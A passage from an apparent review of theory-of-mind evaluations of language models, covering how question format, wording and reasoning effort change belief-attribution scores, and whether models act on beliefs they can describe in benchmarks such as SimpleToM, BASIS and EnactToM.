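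Adding up log probabilities introduces its own bias towards shorter options, because every extra token lowers the total. This could have distorted the behaviour scores in either direction, depending on which action took more words to describe. It doesn't explain the low judgment score, because "Reasonable" is both the shorter option and the correct one. The prompts also differed, and Gu and colleagues used a hosted "Turbo" version of the model, which may not behave exactly like the downloadable one. Running one copy of Llama with both scoring methods would show how much each of these matters.

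Scores can shift a lot even when the scoring method stays the same. Gu and colleagues list the same version of GPT-3.5 as Chung and colleagues, and both studies had it answer with a letter, but it scored 36.5 percent on awareness in one study and 89.6 percent in the other. Chung and colleagues used only about a quarter of the stories, but that could hardly account for a 53-point difference. The instructions around the question probably caused most of it.

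### Newer models

The gap persists in more recent models, at least when they do little or no reasoning before answering. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning switched off. Luna scored 87.2 percent on awareness and 31.0 percent on behaviour and judgment combined, while DeepSeek scored 90.2 and 55.4 percent. GPT-5's combined score in the study by Gu and colleagues was 52.2 percent. Results at these settings are a poor guide to how the strongest models perform when they take time to reason. The characters in the stories were also still always unaware.

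The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* covers stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On its strictest measure, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. But the test questions were about what characters believe and which information they have, so the results don't show whether these models can name a belief but fail to predict the behaviour that follows from it.

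GPT-5 got more than a third of the behaviour questions wrong on *SimpleToM*, yet in the workshop study described earlier it could predict where a mistaken character would look for an object. To predict Mary's behaviour in the Pringles story, it first has to infer that there is something she doesn't know.

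## Yes-or-no questions, likelihood questions and sentence completions

Asking what Mary will do, instead of what she is aware of, changes how much a model has to infer. An experimenter can also test the same belief but ask for a different form of answer, such as a yes or no, a judgement of likelihood or a missing word. Some of these changes hardly affect the results, but one raised GPT-4's worst score on a set of theory-of-mind tests to a perfect one.

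### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

That result comes from 2023, when Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on four of them, including the false belief task. It did worse only on the test of faux pas, which are remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something.

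In one of the stories, Jill has just bought curtains and put them up. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The test asks four questions about each story, and the researchers scored only the last: "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" The right answer is "no" in all 15 stories. Each model went through the stories in 15 separate chats, and 51 people answered them too. (The study had 1,907 participants in all, but only 250 took the five main tests. The other 1,657 took part in follow-ups.)

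GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, it often replied that the story didn't make this clear. GPT-3.5 gave this kind of reply even more often. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, got every story right in all but one of its chats and outscored people.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might rank them correctly but not commit to the most likely one, which they call hyperconservatism. To test these explanations, they changed "Did Lisa know ...?" to "Is it more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know ...?" A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail, and one that couldn't rank the possibilities should rate them equally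 plausible. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it still missed the faux pas in about 9 percent of cases.

### When the speaker does know

"Didn't know" was the right answer to every likelihood question, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored perfectly. *SimpleToM* has the same flaw, but Strachan and colleagues added the missing controls. They wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy at high school who spent his time alone writing poetry. At a reunion ten years later he meets Amanda, a former classmate, who does one of three things:

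- She says she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there, which suggests that she hasn't recognised him.
- She asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way.
- She asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she has recognised him.

Each model gave 90 answers for each type of ending, and 900 people answered one question each. Compared with the neutral ending, people and both GPT models chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas and "knew" more often after the knowing remark. LLaMA2-70B also chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, but its answers to the neutral and knowing endings didn't differ reliably. Its high score on the original test was therefore probably due largely to a bias towards attributing ignorance. It also answered, for every story, that someone had said something they shouldn't have, even when Amanda only asked about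 the bar.

The evidence that the knowing remark had no effect on LLaMA2-70B's answers is fairly weak. The data were only about 1.8 times as likely if the remark had no effect as if it had one (Bayes factor 0.56). The remark may have had a small effect that 90 answers were too few to detect.

The likelihood wording also didn't remove all of GPT-4's caution. These are the answers that endorsed neither possibility:

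| Ending | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 6 of 90 (7%) | 11 of 303 (4%) |
| Neutral | 42 of 90 (47%) | 28 of 303 (9%) |
| Knowledge implied | 17 of 90 (19%) | 0 of 298 |

After a neutral remark, "unsure" is arguably the best answer, and GPT-4 gave it about five times as often as people did. But GPT-4 also answered "unsure" in almost a fifth of cases where the speaker's words implied knowledge. For example, Amanda would be unlikely to ask a stranger whether he still writes poetry, so "unsure" looks too cautious in these cases.

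### Is "unclear" a wrong answer?

A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour thought that GPT-4's original answers might have been reasonable, according to the journal's published *Peer Review Information*. The paper's first draft used a different example, in which Uncle Tom makes an unfortunate remark about an apple pie. The reviewer agreed with the model that Tom might have known the pie was apple. Tom might have assumed that the family knew he disliked apple, when they had forgotten. Something similar had happened with a banana cake to someone the reviewer knew. The reviewer therefore called it "highly questionable" to mark down a non-committal answer.

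Strachan and colleagues replied that people had scored only 78.4 percent on that story, the second lowest score of any item. In the paper, they replaced it with the story about the curtains, on which people scored 92.2 percent. They also pointed out that people almost never declined to commit to an answer.

This shows that GPT-4 answered differently from people, but not that it was wrong. The story leaves out what Lisa knew. People answer by assuming that a friend wouldn't deliberately insult someone's new curtains. GPT-4 could have made the same inference but required more evidence before giving a flat "no". The likelihood question avoids this dispute because the model only has to choose which possibility the story supports better. But the question also supplies both possibilities, so it can't show whether the model would use the inference without being prompted.

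Another reviewer raised a general problem with yes-or-no questions. When given no story and allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", GPT-4 almost always answered "yes" when asked whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. It also answered "yes" to "Is it more likely that Joe knew that Mike was in the cubicles?" The researchers replied that this bias couldn't explain their results, because GPT-4's errors on the original question were nearly all "unclear", and "yes" isn't a possible answer to "knew or didn't know". Both points are right, but the reviewer's check is still worth copying because it takes a minute to run and shows which answer a model tends to give without a story.

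### An unfinished sentence or a question

Instruction-tuned models learn to respond to requests, so asking them to finish a sentence might put them at a disadvantage. Trott and colleagues checked this with the 21 instruction-tuned models in their sample of 41. They illustrate three ways of laying out the story about David's wine, which differ in where the model takes over:

| Layout | What the model is given | Where the model takes over |
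|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The story, ending "David thinks the wine is in the" | Directly after "the" |
| Chat, unfinished sentence | The same text as a user's message | At the start of its reply |
| Chat, question | The story and "Where does David think the wine is?" as a user's message | After "David thinks the wine is in the", which the experimenters have already put into its reply |

Average accuracy was 59.4 percent with completions and 62 percent with questions, a difference of about five of the 192 passages. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the best models did no better with questions. Trott and colleagues reasonably conclude that the format of the prompt doesn't explain why these models do worse than people.

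The test was mild, since the model still completes "David thinks the wine is in the" in the question layout. The comparison also seems to introduce both a question and a chat format. The best completion score, 59.4 percent, matches the one from the main analysis, which used plain text, so it probably comes from the plain-text layout. If so, either the question or the chat format could have caused the improvement.

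A small change in accuracy could also hide a larger change in bias. The question might make models answer Start less often, because "thinks" should be a weaker hint in a question. Reporting the rate of Start answers for each kind of story would test this, though the "thinks" at the start of the reply might preserve some of the hint.

### Letters, words and probabilities

Researchers can also disagree about a model's answer because they measure it differently. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to two words, have it choose a lettered option, or let it write freely and judge the result.

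Comparing the probabilities of specific words can give a different result from reading the model's free-text reply when the model is more likely to write some other word. In an invented example, a model asked about Lisa gives "No" a probability of 0.10, "Yes" 0.02 and "It" 0.80, as the start of "It is unclear". The model would be marked right if "No" were compared with "Yes", but wrong if its reply were read. No published study seems to have measured such a case. GPT-3 scored almost the same by either method on the false-belief passages, but those stories mention a box and a basket, so a model is unlikely to answer with anything else.

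The first word of a written reply can also mislead. In the irony test, GPT gave some replies such as "Yes, they did not believe that", in which the "yes" contradicts the explanation. Strachan and colleagues scored these replies by the explanation. Scoring them by the first word alone would have reversed their scores, although there were few such replies.

Llama-3.1-8B scored about twice as high on *SimpleToM*'s judgment questions when it wrote the letter of its chosen option as when researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the words of each option, though the prompts also differed.

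*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) combines the two methods by comparing the probabilities of the letters "a" and "b", which the paper argues avoids problems with generated text. The comparison prevents rambling or badly formatted replies, but the model still has to match answers to letters and has no way to express doubt. The researchers put the right answer in a random position, so a preference for "a" can't systematically raise or lower the score.

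*CogToM* (2026) uses a more thorough version of this precaution. Each question appears five times, four times with its options rotated and once with them shuffled. A model that always picks the first option will be right in only one of the four rotations, so its average will be near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The average can't distinguish a model that answers half the questions correctly in any order from one whose accuracy depends on the order of the options, but the researchers could distinguish them by counting how often a model gets all five versions right.

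In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from HiToM, a benchmark about nested beliefs such as what Anna thinks Sean thinks. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B then did much better, which suggests that the options had been misleading them. Gong and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the models' success often depends on matching an answer to the list rather than working it out, but in that case removing the list should have lowered their scores.

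Even when a model answers in free text, its answer may be matched to fixed options for scoring. *TactfulToM* (2025), a benchmark about white lies, matches each free-text answer to the closest option by similarity of meaning, by shared words and by the judgment of another language model. "She knew" and "she didn't know" share most of their words, so matching by shared words could easily confuse them. And if every answer has to match some option, "it's unclear" is scored as an option the model didn't choose. *TactfulToM* uses its free-text results for detailed analysis and reports scores from the more structured formats.

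### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

Changing whose belief a question is about can matter more than changing between these formats. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models a statement such as "I believe that p" and asked whether the speaker believes p. The correct answer is "yes" whether or not p is true. Models confirmed false beliefs 80.7 percent of the time when the believer was a third person, such as James or Mary, but only 54.4 percent of the time when it was the user.

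The text in this test states the belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what someone saw, as it does in the story about Sean's book. Models that err typically address the fact instead of the belief. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the study's senior author, James Zou, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth or asks for clarification.

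Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, even though Suzgun and colleagues also accepted "undeterminable" as an answer to that version. They see this as a sign that models depend on superficial wording. But "really" changes the question, which can then be about whether the speaker is sincere, and one sentence from a stranger isn't much evidence of that. People might hesitate too, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without a human comparison.

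The journal version of the study appeared in November 2025 and covered 24 models. It counts as "newer" those released from May 2024 on, starting with GPT-4o. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports their average scores, which can be set beside those from 2024:

| False beliefs confirmed | Third person | User | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
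| Models in the 2024 version | 80.7% | 54.4% | 26.3 points |
| Newer models in the 2025 version | 95% | 62.6% | 32.4 points |

Newer models did better than older ones with both third-person beliefs and the user's own, but they improved much less with the user's, so the gap between the two was larger. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the article, newer models were 1.6 percent less accurate with false third-person beliefs than with true ones, compared with 15.5 percent for older models. When the belief was the user's own, newer models were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for older models.

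The averages combine very different results from individual models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 percent of the user's true beliefs and 64.4 percent of the false ones. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed over 90 percent of the true beliefs but only 14.4 percent of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, confirmed 94.2 percent of the false beliefs, though adding "really" reduced this to 63.6 percent.

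Dolan reports the researchers' suggestion that training has given models a habit of correcting people. This fits the results better than Zou's conclusion that models don't have a good mental model of the user. A model that says Mary holds a false belief 95 percent of the time in third-person questions can presumably represent false beliefs. A user who states a falsehood often needs correcting, but Mary isn't there to be corrected. The habit can still do harm in tutoring, because a tutor has to acknowledge what a student has misunderstood before explaining it, and a model that goes straight to the correction skips that step.

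Models can also answer questions about their own knowledge less accurately than questions about someone else's. Ackerman took models that had partly succeeded at the game described earlier without written reasoning, and asked them direct questions about it. They were right 95.0 percent of the time about what a teammate knew and 99.7 percent of the time about where a mistaken teammate believed an object to be, but only 61.5 percent of the time about what they themselves knew as players. A habit of correcting users can't explain this, since the questions contained no false claim by a user. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of their own knowledge in the way they keep track of other people's.

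### Does reasoning first make models less sensitive to wording?

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, give a cautious yes. They compared Claude with its thinking mode on and off, and also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Most of their tests came from *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an earlier comparison of 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 that used both open and closed questions. Claude answered the classic Sally-Anne questions perfectly in either mode.

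On 14 newly written questions about altered versions of familiar stories, Claude's published scores add up to 10 points out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". When asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude without thinking answered shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had packed the box himself. The researchers gave half marks for corrections like this.

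This comparison may understate the benefit of thinking, because the follow-up question gave the non-thinking version a second chance. But 14 questions are very few, and de Haan and colleagues say they can't quantify the effect. They also mostly changed the stories, not the form of the answer, so a model that does better with a misleading label won't necessarily do better when the question changes from "did she know" to "is it more likely".

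De Haan and colleagues also reproduce benchmark scores from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, and these complicate the picture. One of the benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, has both false-belief and true-belief questions. OpenAI's o3-mini got these scores at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
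| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

On false-belief questions alone, o3-mini appears to go from mediocre to almost perfect as it reasons more. But its average didn't improve, because it increasingly treated characters with true beliefs as mistaken. If every wrong answer named the other location, discrimination was 28, 29 and 28 points at the three levels of reasoning effort. On the same assumption, d′, which allows for the bias, rises from about 0.7 to 2.0, though the last figure depends heavily on a false-belief score so close to 100. So o3-mini may have followed the stories better at high effort while also becoming much more inclined to assume that characters were mistaken. OpenAI's o1 didn't show this trade-off. More effort raised its true-belief score from 37.0 to 49.0 and left its false-belief score near 97.

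Gong and colleagues are more pessimistic than de Haan and colleagues. They compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning ones on three benchmarks. In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, while results on HiToM were mixed. Raising o3's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting reduced its accuracy on HiToM from 83.8 to 69.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, a pattern the researchers describe as a collapse of slow thinking.

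The limit on response length may be a simpler reason for some of these errors. Where they could, Gong and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so many of the long wrong responses may have been cut off before the model reached an answer. This would also explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1 to 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the options could have helped in a similar way if the models had been using some of their tokens to compare them. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the collapse remains.

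Reasoning seems to help most when a detail of the story is easy to miss. It did not stop DeepSeek-R1 from correcting users who had asked only what they themselves believed. Generic step-by-step prompting helped less with behaviour questions than an instruction to consider what people are aware of, and reasoning training, tested without written steps, seemed to strengthen the effect of the word "thinks". A direct test would ask one current model about each belief in one set of stories, using every question format with reasoning switched on and off, and compare how much the answers vary. None of these studies did that, and none included the strongest models of late 2026.

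## When the model itself must act on another's belief

A model that works for Sean has to choose its own action as well as predict his. When he asks it to have a robot fetch his book from the box, it could correctly identify his mistake and the book's real location, and still send the robot to the box because he asked it to.

### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the difference between them the knowing-doing gap. Riemer and colleagues measure the two separately:

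- **Literal loss** is the distance between what the partner does and what the model predicts. In their experiments it is the percentage of wrong predictions, but the definition also allows for predictions about beliefs or intentions.
- **Functional regret** is the reward the model misses by not playing as well as possible against this particular partner. Over T rounds it is the sum of *r\*ₜ − rₜ*, where *r\*ₜ* is the reward from the best possible play in round *t* and *rₜ* is the reward the model actually gets.

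In one example, Llama-2 70B played Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who played the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play has a regret of 0 per round and random play a regret of 1. The model predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

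Even when told what its partner was about to play, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned only from past rounds. Llama's regret fell to 0.10 when the prompt stressed maximising reward and left out the table of payoffs. So at least some of the failure came from handling a long and cluttered prompt, as Riemer and colleagues also suspect.

A small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted the partner's move just 64 percent of the time. Against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret rose to 0.91.

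All these models are now old, and the game has little to do with beliefs. A partner who always plays Rock doesn't need beliefs, and the program that learned from past rounds did well on both measures. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent achieves, not how it achieves it. Testing whether a model acts on beliefs requires a task in which people know different things.

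### Requests that rest on a mistake

Sean's request to the robot closely resembles a software example in *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a user sees an error about a missing package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment with its own set of packages. Reinstalling it would follow the instruction but not fix the error.

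Ruan and colleagues wrote 390 cases of this kind and tested two prompts on them. With the first, they asked a model only for a solution. With the second, they asked it to infer the user's belief and background first, then use them in its solution, all in one reply. The second prompt improved solutions by an average of 13.0 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 11.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two models that gained most.

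This suggests that models often don't use what they could infer about a user. But asking a model about the user's belief also hints that the belief may be wrong, and in these cases it always is. A model that distrusted every request could score well but would be frustrating to work with. Including users with sound requests would show whether the prompt improves judgment or only makes models more suspicious. Another weakness is that Qwen3.8-27B graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades for solutions agreed with human experts' 83 percent of the time.

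### Alice, Bob and the supplied beliefs

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, try to locate the point at which a model goes wrong. They adapted two existing tasks, one about household chores and one about scheduling meetings, so that the people in them have different information. They then tested five things:

- **World:** what is actually the case?
- **Access:** what evidence has each person received?
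- **Belief:** what does each person now think?
- **Decision:** what should someone do, given what that person thinks?
- **Execution:** what happens when the plan runs?

The researchers asked about world and access in one request, and about belief and decision in separate requests, so a mistake about a belief couldn't carry over into the decision. In further conditions, they pointed out each person's evidence or supplied the correct beliefs.

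In the household task, Alice and Bob move objects around a house, and each learns only from what they see, do or hear from the other. The decision question names a person, an object and a goal, and asks where that person would take the object from. The right answer is where the person believes it to be. These are the results at 218 points in the stories, in percent correct:

| Model | Beliefs | Beliefs, evidence pointed out | Decisions | Decisions, beliefs supplied |
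|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 99.9 | 86.2 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 99.6 | 83.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 91.4 | 82.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 100 |

The task in the last column is easy, because the prompt lists everyone's beliefs and the model only has to find the right line and copy the location. The perfect scores there still show that the models understood the question and could answer it in the required form. Their mistakes without the list must therefore come from failing to work out the belief or failing to use it.

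Most of Gemini's mistakes were of the second kind. In 26 of the 218 cases, it described everyone's beliefs correctly when asked about them but gave the wrong location when asked about the errand. Only the question had changed, much as with *SimpleToM*, where reminding a model of its own answer about awareness improved its predictions. If most of Gemini's wrong answers gave the object's real location, this would be another case of reality bias.

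Claude had more trouble with the beliefs themselves. Almost three quarters of its errors about beliefs came in cases where the person had no idea where the object was, so the right answer was "unknown". Pointing out the evidence removed most of its errors overall, so its main difficulty seems to have been identifying what each person had learned.

### Right choices with wrong beliefs

A correct decision is weak evidence that the model has the rest of the person's beliefs right. GPT-6.1 Sol made 183 correct choices, and in 70 of those cases its separate description of people's beliefs contained at least one error. The same was true of 11 of Gemini's 188 correct choices and all 145 of Qwen3.5-4B's.

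These figures somewhat exaggerate the mismatch. Each description has about 13 entries and the choice depends on only one, so a model can be wrong about the lamp and still be right about where Bob thinks the cup is. Counting only the cases where the relevant entry was wrong would give a better estimate of how often a model chose correctly without attributing the right belief.

The same thing happened when people moved through the house. In one test, the researchers chose a route for Alice or Bob to carry an object along, then asked Claude what everyone believed. Every delivery succeeded in the 35 households they compared, but Claude did not describe all the beliefs correctly in any of them. When Claude chose the route itself, it described them all correctly in 25 of the 35. People notice different things on different routes, and Claude apparently kept better track of what they had noticed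 when it had chosen the route.

Models also ran whole households, making up to 20 decisions in each to assign jobs, pass on messages or send someone to look around. Claude, Gemini and GPT each completed 37 or 38 of 40 households, and supplying beliefs changed these totals by at most two. Differences this small mean little because the researchers ran each condition only once. Qwen3.5-27B improved more with beliefs supplied, from 22 households to 30.

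Qwen3.5-9B completed only two households without being given the beliefs and one with them, although it had answered nearly all the single decisions correctly when given the beliefs. In 35 of the 40 runs, it never assigned a job and kept sending people to explore. Its problem was managing the task, but judged by household success alone, it would have seemed not to understand Alice and Bob.

Of three simple scripts, the one that assigned jobs according to what people believed completed 42 of 43 households, while the one that used the objects' real locations completed 13. But the third, which had people explore first, completed 39. A coordinator can therefore do well by letting people find things out, without keeping close track of what they already think.

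### A timetable that is right for A and impossible for B

In the scheduling task, five people called A to E each have a calendar with 16 slots. Each slot is free, holds an appointment that can be moved for a stated penalty, or holds one that can't be moved. Everyone announces their calendar to the group. Two people then learn that one of their movable appointments has become fixed, and they tell either everyone or only one colleague. For each person, the model must find the timetable for five meetings that has the lowest total penalty according to what that person believes. No two meetings can use the same slot because every pair shares a participant.

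In one of the cases, B's appointment in slot 8 could at first move at a cost of 1. B learns that it is now fixed and tells only D. (C's slot 0 also becomes fixed, but no meeting could have used that slot anyway.) This is the cheapest timetable as far as A knows:

| Meeting | Participants | Slot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, D, E | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | A, C, E | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | B, C, E | 2 | 10 |
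| 5 | A, B, D | 5 | 0 |

The total is 14, the lowest possible given A's information, but the timetable fails because B can't free slot 8. Someone who knew this could move the first meeting to slot 4, where it counts for 2 points, for a total of 15. A model that proposed the 15-point timetable on A's behalf would be using information A doesn't have.

Qwen3.5-27B answered a belief question and a planning question about this case in separate requests:

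| Person | Is B's slot 8 fixed, as far as this person knows? | Model's answer about the belief | Model's timetable, judged by the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Wrong | Cheapest possible |
| B | Yes | Right | Impossible |
| C | No | Wrong | Cheapest possible |
| D | Yes | Right | Possible, but costs 22 instead of 15 |
| E | No | Wrong | Cheapest possible |

For every person, the model answered exactly one of the two questions correctly. This case is unusually neat, since the model did well on both questions overall, but it shows how little we can sometimes infer about one answer from the other.

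### What Claude's 67.9 percent measures

Across 91 scheduling stories with five people each, Claude Opus 5.5 described all 455 people's beliefs correctly but found the cheapest timetable for only 309 people, or 67.9 percent. This gap may not mean that Claude is unable to act on beliefs it can describe.

The belief score is strong evidence that Claude kept track of who had heard what, because it could hardly have got everyone right otherwise. In the stories with private messages, so little changes that a model copying the real calendars for everyone would get 98.5 percent of the individual slots right. But it would get every slot right for only 20 percent of the people.

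The planning score is a poor test of whether a model uses those beliefs. In 466 of 485 cases (96.1 percent), the timetable that was best in reality was also best according to the person's beliefs, so a perfect scheduler that ignored beliefs would have scored far higher than Claude. The two usually match because the changes only make appointments harder to move. A plan that works in reality therefore also looks possible to someone who hasn't heard about the changes, and the old information usually doesn't allow a better one.

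Only 19 cases required a timetable different from the best one in reality. Gemini solved all 19, Qwen3.5-27B solved 13, Claude and GPT solved 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models solved none. These cases come from six scheduling problems, which are too few to show whether Claude did worse on them than elsewhere.

Most of Claude's failures were probably in optimisation. On 67 stories that allow a direct comparison, it found the best timetable for 232 of 335 people without help, 259 when the prompt described the correct beliefs in words, and 283 when it gave them in a compact notation. Supplying beliefs that Claude could already work out may have helped by leaving it less to do in one reply. Of the 76 timetables it got wrong with the beliefs in words, 43 broke no constraint but cost too much. Gemini solved all 335 in every condition, so the problems weren't too hard for a current model.

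### Tasks chosen because models fail them

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. In its household tasks, several agents have private information and can exchange only a few messages. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, though they correctly answered an average of 45.0 percent of questions about each other's knowledge.

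The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when every agent had all the information. This largely rules out difficulty moving around or handling objects as a cause of failure, but not difficulty planning under a tight limit on messages. Low scores on the hard tasks are also partly by design, because the generator that produced them worked mostly from examples current models had failed. On the standard half, the gap was reversed, and Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 percent of its attempts but answered only 27.5 percent of the questions correctly.

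### A treasure game with two boxes

Acting on a belief can also mean giving or taking a hint. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two characters in a virtual room with two boxes. One character knows which box holds a treasure and must either help or mislead the other. Over ten rounds they move, turn, show facial expressions and occasionally talk. The second character then opens whichever box it has come closest to.

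The researchers ran 200 games with each of 11 open vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. No model both sent clear signals and responded to them. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL moved and looked towards the treasure quite consistently when it was supposed to help, but the other character's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. In one game played by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first character correctly said that the treasure was in the light box, and the second acknowledged this but then stepped towards the dark box.

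Many of the failures had simpler causes. Both LLaVA models and the smallest Qwen model usually didn't get the second character to either box. With the smallest InternVL model, both characters tended to drift forward and to the right, regardless of where the treasure was. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL model gave clearer signals when it was helping if the camera image was replaced with a blank one, so the images seem to have interfered with its signaling.

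Every prompt listed the preferences of the character who knows the secret and the positions of everything in the room, which rules out some problems with memory and inference for that character. None of the main scores measure what the second character inferred, so they can't show whether that character failed to read the other's hints or failed to act on them. Yan and colleagues also tested a system with a component built for reasoning about beliefs, and its games ended as expected 70 to 92 percent of the time, so the game is winnable. The study had no human players. It also tested no model above 15 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about the strongest current systems.

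### Giving someone a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false belief task. The model has to arrange events so that a character ends up with a particular belief. It can move people and objects between rooms but can't tell anyone anything. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can put her and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

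Each of the 600 tasks had a matching version in which the model read a story and answered questions about the same beliefs. It passed only if every answer was right. These are the pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the published counts:

| | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
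| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| People | 54.8 | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but less than half as good as GPT-5 at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It passed 74 tasks only when acting and 62 only when answering questions. It passed the action version of 73 percent of the tasks whose questions it failed, compared with 82 percent of those whose questions it passed. Some of this mismatch is chance, because GPT-5 attempted each version only once, but its wrong answers were clearly poor predictors of wrong actions.

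The other 160 tasks, in which everyone should end up with true beliefs, help show why the models failed. The published statistics imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 86 percent of them, so it could use the controls well enough. It passed none of the false-belief tasks, which suggests that it didn't keep people from seeing what happened. Always leaving everyone in the room would produce this pattern, and would be the equivalent of a reality bias in action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only about 64 percent of the true-belief tasks, so many of its failures probably had more to do with planning than with false beliefs.

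Planning could still be a cause, because false beliefs usually take more steps to arrange. Both people and models also scored lower when they had to arrange more beliefs at once. Slater and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps separately from the type of belief, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

The human score is a rough guide at best. The 40 participants first passed two practice tasks, and they used a visual interface because people had done unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot. Still, their scores varied less than GPT-5's did between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception. The setting doesn't affect who saw what, so GPT-5 may have relied partly on irrelevant details.

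## What format effects show about theory-of-mind tests

Researchers could draw at least three conclusions from format effects, but each depends on at least one doubtful premise. One is that a model whose answer changes with the wording may not be following the character's beliefs at all. Another is that direct prompts are misleading, so researchers should use only indirect ones. A third is that a model with one good score might have the ability and merely fail to show it elsewhere.

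### What the tests are meant to measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. People disagree about what ability theory-of-mind tests should measure. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computation. Some researchers also require the computation to work like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the reasoner uses in reverse to infer a belief from an action.

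Hu and colleagues imagine a robot whose only rule is to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a dot on its forehead has to reach for its own head instead of the reflection. But the robot wouldn't recognise itself, and its success wouldn't make the test useless for children. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had argued that if models pass theory-of-mind tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. The robot example shows a third possibility, which is that models could pass without having theory of mind even though the tests do measure it in people.

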